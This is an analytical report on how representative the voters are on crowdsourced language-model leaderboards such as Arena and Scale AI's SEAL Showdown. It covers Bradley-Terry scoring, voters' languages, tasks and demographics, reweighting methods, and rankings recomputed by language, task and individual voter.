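# Representativeness of voters on crowdsourced language model leaderboards

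## How anonymous votes become a ranking, and what representative would mean

Crowdsourced leaderboards rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by the preferences of people who visit a website. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and picks the better answer. The site's operator turns many such choices into a score for each model. Many other tests give every model a fixed list of questions with known answers, but these are of little use for judging advice, letters or open discussion, where no single answer is right.

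The largest platform of this kind is Arena, which began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. In a press release that month, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By the summer, Arena had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, according to *$100M in eight months* by its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos.

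Arena also sells model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgments. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June. In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) on the trade site HedgeCo.Net. Developers use the votes for more than publicity. Arena passes some of its visitors' feedback to them, according to its *How It Works* page. It also lets them test unreleased models on the public under code names. The preferences of Arena's voters can therefore affect products used by people who have never voted there.

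### From a prompt to a score

Arena calls one blind comparison a battle. A visitor writes the prompt, since Arena supplies none, and two models answer side by side. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the platform's makers set out their method, a visitor can keep chatting with both models until one stands out. The visitor then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or both are bad. Arena shows the models' names after the vote. It then draws a new pair for the next prompt, as its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still described in November 2026.

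Nobody tells the voter what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparison because they thought it would be hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard. One voter may value correctness and another brevity or a friendly tone, and the vote records the preference but not the reason.

Only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also choose two named models and compare them, but Arena keeps those votes for research. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking has also drawn on ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model. Arena converts 10% of them into battles between two randomly chosen models. The visitor may decline to judge, and Arena counts only those of these battles in which one answer won.

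To get from votes to scores, Arena fits a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each language model one number, its Bradley-Terry score. If model A has the score a and model B the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where P is a probability and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the stronger model about 73%. The fitting procedure looks for the set of scores under which the votes actually cast are most probable. This is fairer than a simple count of wins, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents gains less from beating them.

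The published scores are on a different scale, borrowed from chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the change "purely cosmetic". The constants appear in the platform's older code, which bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces: a base of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1,000. With these constants a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a difference of 1 in the formula above equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. For a pair of models the conversion from wins to points is

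lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of battles that the first model wins.

The formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. *Human level representation?*, a forum thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes older code that counted "tie" and "both are bad" each as half a win for each model, so a visitor who rejected both answers had the same effect on the scores as one who liked both equally. Arena may have changed the rule since.

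Small differences in points separate the top models. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models. The first had 1,527 points and the tenth had 1,501. By the formula, this 26-point lead means that the first model wins about 54 of every 100 battles between the two that have a winner.

The formula has a term for each language model but none for the voter. If programmers prefer model A and schoolteachers prefer model B, the scores are therefore a single compromise between the two groups, which depends on how many votes each group cast. Arena can add other terms, as it does for style control, which estimates the scores with differences in length and formatting held equal.

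### Representative of whom

A sample is representative only in relation to a stated target population, which here means the people whose preferences a ranking is taken to describe. It is representative on a given question if its result is close to the result of asking the whole population. The same votes can therefore represent one population but not another. Arena's votes are a very good record of what Arena's voters prefer, but they may not describe the preferences of all chatbot users or all adults in a country. Anyone who cites the leaderboard as evidence about those groups is also claiming that Arena's voters represent them.

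Angelopoulos compares the platform to a democracy and writes that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". The comparison is loose, because an election gives one vote to each person on a roll of eligible voters, and Arena has no roll. People decide for themselves whether to visit, vote, and come back, which statisticians call self-selection. Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 voters by January 2024 and estimated that more than a million people had visited the site by March. Even allowing for the two months between the counts, fewer than one visitor in ten seems to have voted. Some of the others came only to chat with a model.

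Self-selection can distort a ranking when whatever draws people to the site, such as an interest in programming, is also associated with a preference for certain answers. It has no effect on the ranking if the people who vote like the same answers as the people who stay away.

It helps to consider voters, their prompts and the votes Arena counts separately, because each can match the target population even when the others do not.

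**People.** In this sense, voters are representative if they resemble the target population in the respects that affect their preferences, such as language, occupation or experience with chatbots. Having users in 150 countries would not establish this, because most of them could still come from one profession.

**Prompts.** Because voters write their own prompts, the mix of people affects the mix of tasks. Even a balanced set of voters might bring unusual tasks, since someone who tries out riddles on Arena may use a chatbot at work only for email. The mix can also change when Arena asks for votes at a different point in people's use of the site. In the May 2026 change, the battles that Arena took from ordinary chats had longer and harder prompts than the rest, with more coding and more detailed instructions, although they came from visitors to the same site.

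Arena lets people vote as many times as they like, so someone who votes a hundred times has as much influence as a hundred people who vote once. The early data of Chiang and colleagues hold 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, or about 2.7 each, but a small group could still have voted far more often than that. Arena doesn't count every vote. According to Arena, its limits on frequently repeated prompts removed around 10% of submitted votes when it tightened them in July 2025. It also discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name and, since September 2025, votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary. These filters are meant to remove bad data, and they don't make the remaining voters more representative of an outside population.

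Survey researchers have two standard ways of doing that. They can recruit a stratified sample, which contains set numbers of people from each chosen group, such as women over 60 or men under 30. Or they can use post-stratification, which reweights an existing sample so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. Post-stratification requires knowing which group each voter belongs to, and it cannot correct for a group that has no voters. It also assumes that the members of a group who voted prefer the same answers as the members who did not, which is hard to check. A stratified sample has a milder version of the same problem, since people can turn down an invitation.

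Arena reweights its data by model. Since July 2025, it has given battles less weight the more often they appear, so that new or retired models with few battles are treated fairly. Its changelog, up to late October 2026, records no weighting by voter group.

### How the mix of voters can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, two groups of people vote on models A and B. Group P casts 80% of the votes and prefers A by 60 to 40. Group Q casts 20% and prefers B by 70 to 30. The target population is half P and half Q.

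| | Votes as cast | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of group P (60% for A) | 80% | 50% |
| Weight of group Q (30% for A) | 20% | 50% |
| Share of battles that A wins | 54% | 45% |
| A's lead in points | about +28 | about −35 |

With the votes as cast, A wins 54% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%) and leads by about 28 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the November 2026 text leaderboard. With the two groups weighted equally, A wins 45% and trails by about 35 points. Both results come from the same honest votes, and only the weights differ. The 28-point lead doesn't describe either group, since A leads by about 70 points in group P and trails by about 147 in group Q.

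Post-stratification would correct the count by weighting each vote from group P by 0.625 and each vote from group Q by 2.5. This would increase the random error, because a fifth of the votes would then carry half of the total weight.

With two groups, the error is the difference between group P's share of the votes and its share of the target population, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' support for A. Both differences here are 30 percentage points, so the error is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the gap between 54% and 45%. The error would be zero if the groups voted in proportion to their shares of the population or if they supported A equally. Judging a real leaderboard therefore requires knowing both who votes and how far their preferences differ from other people's.

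Collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise but leaves it about 63 points from the correct figure for the target population. If the votes are independent, 1,000 of them give A a lead of 28 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 22 points either way. With 100,000 votes, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

Arena's published margins are of this kind. Beside each model's rank, Arena prints a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks the model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the scores. The spread accounts for chance variation among votes like those already cast, but not for people who don't vote.

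Arena tells visitors in its FAQ that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes do make the leaderboard more reliable, at least in terms of random error, but they make it more representative only if they come from people who were underrepresented in the earlier votes. In the example, A would still lead after another million votes in the same proportions, and would fall behind only if group P's share of the votes dropped below two-thirds.

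Past voters now also influence a model's score before anyone has voted on that model. On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a labelled preliminary score that Arena updates once enough human votes arrive. The preliminary score is based on votes from a system that Arena trained on millions of earlier human votes to predict which answer people will prefer. In Arena's own test, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. That test measures agreement with Arena's voters, so if one group is over-represented among them, its preferences carry over into the preliminary scores.

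## What the platforms' own records show about their voters

Arena's data releases contain prompts, answers and verdicts, from which anyone can count languages and topics, but nothing about voters' age, sex, education or occupation. Scale AI, which runs a smaller voting platform, has some of this information about its users, and a team of Danish researchers asked their volunteers for it. Both sets of figures help judge common claims about Arena's voters, although each platform found its voters differently.

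### Languages and countries

By January 2024, 77% of the conversations on Arena were in English and 5% in Chinese, according to Chiang and colleagues. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each accounted for less than 2%.

English's share of battles fell soon afterwards. In a preliminary economics draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed two of Arena's public data releases. English accounted for 54.3% of the 106,134 battles from June to August 2024 and 52.5% of the 135,634 battles from April to July 2025. Arena's own account of the later release, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, also puts English at slightly more than half. The same release has 126 language labels, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). Software assigned these labels and can misidentify the language of a short or mixed prompt,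 so the true number of languages may be lower.

The counts may have used different methods of detecting languages, but that alone probably doesn't explain a drop of more than 20 points. Other languages went from less than a quarter of the conversations to almost half. A shift of this size can change the ranking even when no voter changes their mind. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) calls the voters a "large and changing public" and argues that their standards have also risen.

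Figures on users' countries are scarcer. Arena claimed users in 150 countries but gave no breakdown. The best published figures concern Search Arena, a section of the site for models that can search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,069 conversations collected from that section between March 18 and May 8, 2025, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Judging by IP addresses, 18.7% of the users were in the United States, 9.9% in Russia, 5.9% in Germany and 5.5% in China. English made up 58.3% of the data, Russian 11.8% and Chinese 7.0%.

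The share of English was thus about three times the share of American users, so much of the English must have come from people in other countries. Language is therefore a poor indicator of a user's country. Network addresses are better, but they can also be wrong, because a visitor using a virtual private network appears to be wherever its server is.

These country figures also describe everyone who chatted, not only those who voted. The Search Arena data contain 12,652 votes, about one for every two conversations. Miroyan and colleagues warn that their data may have demographic skews, partly because some users choose not to vote. Search Arena users also wanted answers from the web, so they may differ from visitors to the main text leaderboard.

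### What visitors ask for

Arena published the share of prompts in each of seven categories with its July 2025 data release. Hard prompts were the largest category (37.33%), followed by coding (25.78%), instruction following (21.01%), multi-turn conversations (17.76%), long prompts (13.46%), creative writing (11.65%) and mathematics (6.94%). The shares add up to about 134% because one prompt can belong to several categories.

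Arena took these figures from the new version of its website, launched on May 27, 2025. It counted only the first vote in each session, a continuous conversation in which the visitor may vote repeatedly. This keeps a long session about one subject from adding many similar prompts to the total. The leaderboard also counts later votes, so the shares describe sessions better than they describe the votes behind the ranking.

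A language model assigns several of the labels, including "hard", and it makes mistakes. LMArena tested this model on a small set of prompts classified by four larger models, counting a prompt as hard if at least two of the four labelled it hard. The model correctly marked 60% of the hard prompts, and 79% of the prompts it marked as hard were hard by this standard. If it had the same error rates on the site's real traffic, the true share of hard prompts would be about 49% (37.33% × 0.791 / 0.599) instead of 37%. A similar correction would lower the mathematics share slightly, from 6.9% to about 6.4%.

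Comparisons of Arena's category shares across years are even less reliable, because they partly reflect changes in the labelling model. The share of instruction-following prompts fell sharply in 2025, and Arena attributes most of the fall to replacing its labelling model with a stricter one.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorted the prompts in an Arena dataset by subject. About 30% were about programming and software development, and the paper describes "a clear skew" towards topics that interest developers and people who follow AI. One question appeared repeatedly because users had adopted it as a test of models, so some visitors come to see what a model can do and don't need the answer.

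### Arena's tasks beside ordinary ChatGPT use

A large share of coding prompts matters for representativeness only if the target population asks for less coding. The obvious comparison is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI and academic economists published in September 2025. Caoui used a language model to assign each English-language Arena battle to one of that study's topics.

| Main topic of English-language battles | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
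|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Mathematics | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Other or multimedia | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Caoui reports that mathematics and coding made up 21% of the battles across both periods, and that their share on ChatGPT fell from 12% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025. Comparing the years separately is fairer. The two topics made up about 25% of Arena's English-language battles in 2024, twice their share on ChatGPT, and about 17% in 2025, more than three times their share on ChatGPT. Technical prompts became less common on both services but declined faster on ChatGPT.

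Arena therefore has a larger share of technical prompts than ChatGPT, although most of its prompts are on other subjects. Information, writing and practical guidance made up almost three-quarters of Arena's English-language battles in 2025, and according to Caoui these are also the three most common topics on ChatGPT.

This comparison depends heavily on the choice of categories. Arena reports 25.78% coding for the same data release in which Caoui finds 13.1%. Arena marks whether a conversation involves any code, while Caoui classifies each conversation by its main topic. A request to explain an error message that includes a few lines of code might count as coding under the first method and as seeking information under the second. Arena's figure also covers all languages and only the first vote in each session. Comparing 25.78% with ChatGPT's 5.1% would make technical prompts look five times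 as common on Arena, but the ratio is a little over three when the categories match.

Even the matched comparison has weaknesses. Caoui used the topics from OpenAI's classifier but did his own labelling, so the two sets of labels may contain different errors. ChatGPT is also only one product, and its share of coding doesn't include the work programmers do with language models in dedicated coding tools.

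The ChatGPT study also separated work messages from others. According to Caoui, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Arena's release has no such label, so researchers can't tell whether a visitor who asked for a business letter intended to send it.

### What the vote log leaves out

Arena's count of voters is less certain than its count of votes. Chiang and colleagues describe a check for suspicious voting that treats each network address as one user. Students in a dormitory may share an address and be counted as one user, while a person who votes at home, at work and on a phone is counted as three. If the 90,051 users in their early data were also counted by network address, the actual number of people could be higher or lower.

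In the released 2024 data, each user has an anonymous identifier, and Caoui counts 49,382 users across 106,134 battles. The 2025 data identify only sessions. Caoui counts 115,372 of these, the longest with 118 votes, but a person who visited on ten days could account for ten sessions. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how much of the 2025 vote came from regular visitors.

Each row of the 2025 release contains a vote, the conversation, the vote's position in its session, labels for language and type of task, and the counts of length and formatting that Arena needs for style control. Researchers can use these data to reweight the votes by language or task, but not by age, sex, education or occupation.

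Arena does not appear to have published a survey of its voters, but it may hold unpublished data about them. Under LMArena's *Privacy Policy* (2025), it may collect a person's city, country, postal code, age, network address, device type and survey answers, though it may not have all of these for every voter. The policy also says that the service is not intended for anyone under 18, so if visitors comply, the votes leave out teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork.

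### The claim that voters are mostly male and technical

There is no public data on the sex of Arena's voters, though people who write about Arena often assume that most are men with technical jobs. The figure of "80% male" that circulates online appears to be one blogger's estimate. It could be roughly right, since many communities of AI enthusiasts have more men than women.

The evidence that voters hold technical jobs is indirect. Caoui writes that Arena attracts researchers, engineers and "technically engaged early adopters", but gives no data on occupations. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) refers to platforms that "draw mostly tech enthusiasts". Arena's own descriptions are broader but also lack figures. In its January 2026 press release, LMArena lists developers, researchers, knowledge workers and enthusiasts among its users.

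The prompts and the timing of the votes are better evidence about the voters. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena received one or two thousand votes a day in its first year, with jumps when it added new models or updated the leaderboard. Many of the people who arrived on those days had probably heard the news, which suggests an interest in AI. The timing is weaker evidence of their occupations, and the platform has grown enormously since then.

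A coding prompt doesn't necessarily come from a programmer either. Scale AI has job titles for the users of its chat application, and *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares their questions by occupation. Only 30.4% of the questions about technology and software came from people who worked in software engineering, data or IT. "Technology" is a wider category than coding, and Arena may attract more programmers than Scale does. Still, it is unsafe to infer that a quarter of Arena's voters are programmers from the fact that a quarter of its prompts involve code.

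Arena now has a separate ranking based on the hardest prompts from what LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* calls "expert users", but the ranking doesn't show what proportion of all voters are experts.

### SEAL Showdown, where the operator knows its voters

In September 2025 Scale AI, which sells labelled data to AI developers, launched a voting platform called SEAL Showdown. Its voters are Scale's contributors, who carry out tasks for the company. According to Gu and colleagues, contributors get free access to leading models through an internal chat application, which they can use for work or private purposes. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg that voting is voluntary and unpaid, and that contributors see the free access as a perk because it would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month.

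SEAL Showdown collects votes differently from Arena. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a user starts a conversation with a model of their choice. Occasionally, the application offers a comparison, which the user may refuse before seeing any answers. If the user accepts, their current model and a second model both answer the latest prompt, with their names hidden. The user can choose the left or right answer, or call both good or both bad. The application then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer, and suggests switching to the winning model.

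Showdown asks for votes in the middle of ordinary use, whereas visitors to Arena's battle mode come to compare models. This should make Showdown's prompts more typical of everyday use. It also means that the user has always chosen one of the two models, and the conversation so far may suit that model better. Scale adds a term to its Bradley-Terry regression to allow for this advantage. It also adds terms for style control, because Showdown's voters tended to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers.

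Scale verifies its users, allows each person only one account, and reads their education from their résumés. The technical report gives this profile:

| Characteristic | Shares |
|---|---|
| Continent | Asia 32.3%, North America 25.0%, Europe 20.4%, all others 22.3% |
| Age | under 25: 23.2%, 25 to 34: 35.0%, 35 to 54: 34.4%, 55 and over: 7.4% |
| Education | Professional 35.3%, college 32.0%, graduate 21.3%, high school or below 5.1%, other 6.4% |
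| Language of prompts | English 64.8%, Spanish 9.2%, Japanese 3.6%, Portuguese 3.4%, Turkish 2.3%, all others 16.7% |

The median age of Showdown's users is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or over. Showdown would therefore be a weak basis for claims about adults in general, even though its operator knows who the voters are. The published profile does not include users' sex.

Scale AI writes that 88.6% of users have a college degree, but this figure includes students who have not finished one. It is the sum of the professional, college and graduate groups, and the report's appendix defines "college" as current enrollment in a college or university program. Without the college group, the figure is 56.6%. The report describes these users as holders of an advanced or professional degree, but its "professional" group also includes people with a bachelor's degree and a job. The college group makes up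 32.0% of users, although only 23.2% of users are under 25, so either many of the students are older or the classification put some graduates in the wrong group. Despite these problems, the share of users with a high school education or less is very small, at 5.1%.

Showdown's records also show how much repeat voters contribute, which Arena's public data do not. About 60% of participants took part in three battles or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of all battles, so a small group of very active voters can't dominate the ranking. Scale also concludes that its voters are casual users, not enthusiasts. The vote counts don't establish this, because an AI enthusiast or a professional evaluator of AI answers can still skip most of the comparisons the application offers.

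Gu and colleagues knew voters' occupations, so they could test whether occupation is related to the models people prefer. They fitted one statistical model to the votes using only length, formatting and similar features, and another that also included the voter's profession. The second fitted significantly better, even after they controlled for the topic of the prompt. In 32,535 battles about coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models more highly than other people did. The test shows that preferences differ between professions, but not by how much. It suggests that the lack of occupations in Arena's log could matter, since two groups of voters can disagree even on the same kind of task.

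### Voting sites in Denmark and France

The Danish survey offers rare evidence of how a site's recruitment of voters affects who they are. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, used a website to compare 18 models in Danish. The site showed each volunteer two anonymous models. The volunteer chose at least three prompts from a list of 100, read the answers, and said which model was better. The researchers had 477 responses when they wrote the paper.

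Holm and colleagues promoted the site through social media and newsletters, mostly on channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals. Volunteers could fill in a form about themselves before voting, and the answers suggested a bias towards young men who worked in AI. People often attribute the same profile to Arena's voters, and for this site there is data to support it. But the form was optional, so those who filled it in may differ from those who didn't, and the survey was very small by Arena's standards. They were still trying to reach a larger and more varied group.

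Voters in the Danish survey could only choose prompts from a list, for which the researchers had written one prompt for each of 100 popular uses of generative AI. A programmer could not fill the data with their own programming questions. The list limited how far voters' occupations could shape the mix of prompts, though their preferences could still be unusual. On Arena, an unusual group of voters can affect both the mix of prompts and the preferences recorded.

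The French government runs a voting site, compar:IA, where people writing mainly in French compare anonymous models. A national site can fill a language gap, since French made up less than 2% of Arena's early conversations. But visitors to compar:IA also choose whether to take part, and one can't infer their age or occupation from their language.

### Why one platform's profile doesn't fit another

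Showdown's figures may not be a reliable way to fill the gaps in Arena's records. Both platforms use blind comparisons and have voters around the world, but people join them differently. Showdown's voters have given Scale a résumé and accepted its offer of free models, while Arena's voters need only find a public website. People join Scale for reasons that don't apply to Arena, such as a need for flexible paid work, and those reasons may be related to their age, education and country.

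The two groups differ in the languages they use. Russian and Chinese were the second and third most common languages on Search Arena, at 11.8% and 7.0%. Neither is among the ten most common on Showdown, where the tenth, Indonesian, has 1.2%. Given this difference, there is little reason to assume that the groups match in the characteristics that only Scale has published.

Coding makes up 12.4% of prompts on Showdown, close to Caoui's 13.1% for English-language battles on Arena. Task shares are hard to compare across platforms, though, because they vary even within one platform depending on who counts and how.

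| Source | What counts as coding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Arena prompts in its "coding" category | 25.78% |
| *Who Defines "Best"?* | Arena prompts about programming and software development | about 30% |
| Caoui | English-language Arena battles with coding as their main topic, 2025 | 13.1% |
| Scale AI | Showdown prompts that ask for code | 12.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | Showdown battles about a coding task | about 30% |

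The last figure is the 32,535 coding battles divided by the 108,176 battle prompts that Gu and colleagues analysed, which is valid only if both counts cover the same period. The two lower figures come from methods that give each prompt or battle a single label. Depending on which rows are compared, Arena can look more than twice as technical as Showdown, about as technical, or less than half as technical.

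The Danish profile is just as hard to apply to Arena. The researchers recruited through AI channels, and their volunteers worked in AI. This fits the suspicion that a site known mainly to AI enthusiasts will have similar voters. Arena may have been such a site in 2023, but with more than 10 million monthly visitors in 2026, it must also reach many people who are not AI enthusiasts, though these visitors do not necessarily vote.

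Arena could settle much of this itself by asking a random sample of people about their age, sex, education and occupation just after they vote. The results would have to give more weight to frequent voters, because the leaderboard counts votes, not people. Some people would refuse to answer, as they did in Denmark, but Arena could at least compare respondents' languages and prompts with everyone else's.

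## The same votes recounted by language, task and individual voter

A public vote log shows who votes and, to some extent, whether different voters rank the models differently. To compare voters, researchers keep every vote as it was cast and split the log by something it records, such as the prompt's language or subject, or the voter's identifier. They then fit Bradley-Terry scores to each part, which gives a ranking for each. They usually compare two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings put the models in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

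Scores from separate fits are not on a common scale. Adding 20 points to every model on a list does not change any of the predicted wins, so only score differences within a list are meaningful. A model that scores 1,549 on one list and 1,527 on another has not necessarily done better on the first.

Each subset of the votes is also smaller than the whole, so its results have more random error. For a model that wins about half of its n battles against opponents of known strength, the 95% margin of error is about 680/√n points, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Arena's published margins are close to this, at ±10 for a model with 4,273 votes and ±47 for one with 179.

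### Arena's lists by task and language

Arena publishes its own recounts, letting visitors filter the leaderboard by language or type of prompt. In November 2025 it added eight lists for occupational fields such as software, law and medicine. These fields describe the prompts, not the voters' jobs. Arena also added a list for "expert" prompts, which it selects by the depth of reasoning and specificity they require. They make up 5.5% of all prompts.

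The lists vary greatly in how firmly they establish first place.

| List | Score of the first model | Its votes | Lead over the second | Ranks it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, November 2026 | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 4 points | 1 to 3 |
| Multi-turn conversations, November 2026 | 1,564 ± 25 | 605 | 19 points | 1 to 3 |
| French, December 2025 | 1,503 ± 47 | 179 | 1 point | 1 to 38 |

The same three models appear to lead both the overall list and the list for multi-turn conversations, in the same order, judging by the developers and prices that Arena prints beside each entry. The first two are Google models and the third is a Meta model. The leader is ahead by 4 points overall and by 19 in multi-turn conversations, but that difference could easily be chance. The top two models' scores on the multi-turn list have margins of error of ±25 and ±12, which gives the 19-point lead a margin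 of about ±28 if the errors are independent.

Further down, the order does change. Anthropic's best model on the overall list, in fourth place, is not among the first ten for multi-turn conversations. The model may be weaker in long conversations, but the tenth model on the Arena multi-turn list could hold any rank from 3 to 30, so a difference of a few places there is weak evidence. With hundreds of models on each list, some will also move a long way by chance, and readers are most likely to notice those.

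The French list shows how little a small recount can establish. In December 2025 it had 52,096 votes for 178 models. Each vote concerns two models, so the average model had about 585. A model from the Chinese company Baidu came first with 179 votes, but the Arena table gave its possible rank as anywhere from 1 to 38. A model from the French company Mistral came fifth with a score of 1,479 ± 25, and its possible ranks ran from 1 to 40. That range is too wide to show whether French speakers prefer a French developer's answers. Only a very large difference between French-speaking voters' preferences and everyone else's would have been visible in the list.

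A list for a common type of prompt has less of this problem. On November 22, 2026, prompts about software and IT accounted for 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total on Arena's text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the software list by 1 point and the overall list by 7. Earlier that month, even the overall score of a recently added model like this one had a margin of about ±10 points, so the difference between the two leads could be due to chance.

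The rankings look more alike in these lists than they are, for two reasons. First, the overall list includes the software votes. If they make up a third of it, the gap between software prompts and all other prompts is about one and a half times the gap between the software list and the overall list. Second, some prompts have the wrong task label. In LMArena's test of its labelling model, 83% of the prompts labelled as mathematics and 88% of those labelled as creative writing were labelled correctly. The rest belong to other subjects, which moves each list closer to the overall order.

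Arena also changes its category definitions and scoring methods. In October 2025 it stopped counting prompts as coding if they only resembled code, such as text containing Markdown, and applied the new rule to old votes. When it began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. A model's rank on a task list can therefore change even if voters' preferences do not. These shifts can be traced in Arena's public dataset of past leaderboard tables.

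Splitting the votes by task also keeps the voting setting the same. Copilot Arena, a separate platform, collects votes from programmers in their code editor while they work. A different ranking there would not alone show that programmers have unusual preferences, because the platform differs from Arena in its task, which is to continue code already on the screen, and its set of models, as well as its voters. Recounting one site's votes holds more of these conditions fixed, but provides information only about people who came to that site.

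### A separate ranking for each voter

People who use the same language or bring the same kind of task may still disagree. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked the models separately for each voter. It used 33,000 conversations that LMSYS (2023), the research group then running Arena, collected between April and June 2023. The conversations cover 20 models and 13,383 users.

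Few of these users had voted often enough, so Gârbacea and colleagues kept only the 115 who had taken part in at least 25 battles. These users had written 59 different prompts on average, and the most active had written 380. They were under 1% of the users but contributed roughly 6,800 prompts, about a fifth of the data. A small minority of voters therefore had a large influence on Arena's early rankings.

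Gârbacea and colleagues computed two rankings from the votes of each of the 115 voters, one using Bradley-Terry scores and the other using Elo ratings. In Elo, the system used in chess, every model starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses a few after each battle. They then compared each voter's ranking with the overall one, counting only the models that voter had judged.

| Correlation with the overall ranking | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
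|---|---|---|
| Average over 115 voters | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest voter | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Voters whose own correlation is statistically significant | 42.6% | 9.6% |

Under Bradley-Terry, 66 of the 115 voters had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking does not describe most individual users and is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. If that were right, it would hardly matter whether Arena's voters represent other people, since the ranking would not even represent the voters.

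The correlations don't support so strong a conclusion, because a ranking of 20 models based on 59 votes contains a great deal of chance. Suppose that all voters had exactly the same preferences. Their personal rankings would still differ, since each person saw different pairs and different answers. How far they would differ can be estimated. A person who casts V votes on 20 models judges each model in about V/10 battles, and the earlier formula gives the margin of error. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation s, and the random error in a personal score has a standard deviation e, the expected correlation with the true scores is

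r = s / √(s² + e²)

With s set at 100 points, identical voters would produce these results:

| Votes by one person | Battles per model | Margin of error | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | ±430 points | 0.41 |
| 59 | 5.9 | ±280 points | 0.57 |
| 380 | 38 | ±110 points | 0.87 |

These figures are somewhat too high, because more than a third of Arena's votes in its first 16 months were ties or rejections of both answers. If such votes carried no information, the expected correlation for 59 votes would fall to about 0.49. The average correlation for the Elo rankings was 0.43.

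So the small number of votes per person could account for most of the apparent disagreement, but the estimate depends on s. If s is 70 points, 59 votes would give an expected correlation of 0.44 even if every vote had a winner, leaving almost no disagreement to attribute to personal taste. If s is 150 points, the expected correlation would be 0.72, and real differences between people would have to be considerable. The calculation also treats Spearman's correlation as an ordinary correlation between scores, which is accurate enough for this purpose.

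Chance of this kind doesn't explain the Bradley-Terry average of 0.04, which is far below any of these values. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths them towards the crowd's ranking. But each person's Elo ratings came only from that person's votes. With few votes, the ratings stay close to 1,000 for every model, which makes them more equal but doesn't move them towards the crowd's order. If the votes had been unrelated to the overall ranking, Elo ratings based on them would be very unlikely to show a correlation of 0.43 with it.

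A more likely reason is that Bradley-Terry is unreliable with so little data. Many models will have won all three or four of their battles judged by a given voter. Such a model has no best-fitting finite score, because a higher score always makes the observed wins more probable. The order among unbeaten models may therefore depend on where the software stops raising their scores. Elo avoids this because a single win moves a rating by at most 32 points in the version used here.

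Gârbacea and colleagues tested the reliability of their averages over the 115 people. The 95% confidence interval for Elo runs from 0.39 to 0.48, and the one for Bradley-Terry includes zero. Separating individual taste from chance would require knowing what voters with identical tastes would have produced. Drawing 59 votes at random from the whole crowd, treating them as one person's, and repeating this many times would show this directly. One could also split each person's votes into two halves and check whether the two resulting rankings agree with each other better than they agree with the crowd's.

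#### Topics and writing style

Gârbacea and colleagues have other evidence that the differences are real. They tried to predict each voter's scores for the 20 models from the topics and style of the voter's prompts. If a voter's departures from the overall ranking were pure chance, the prompts could not predict them.

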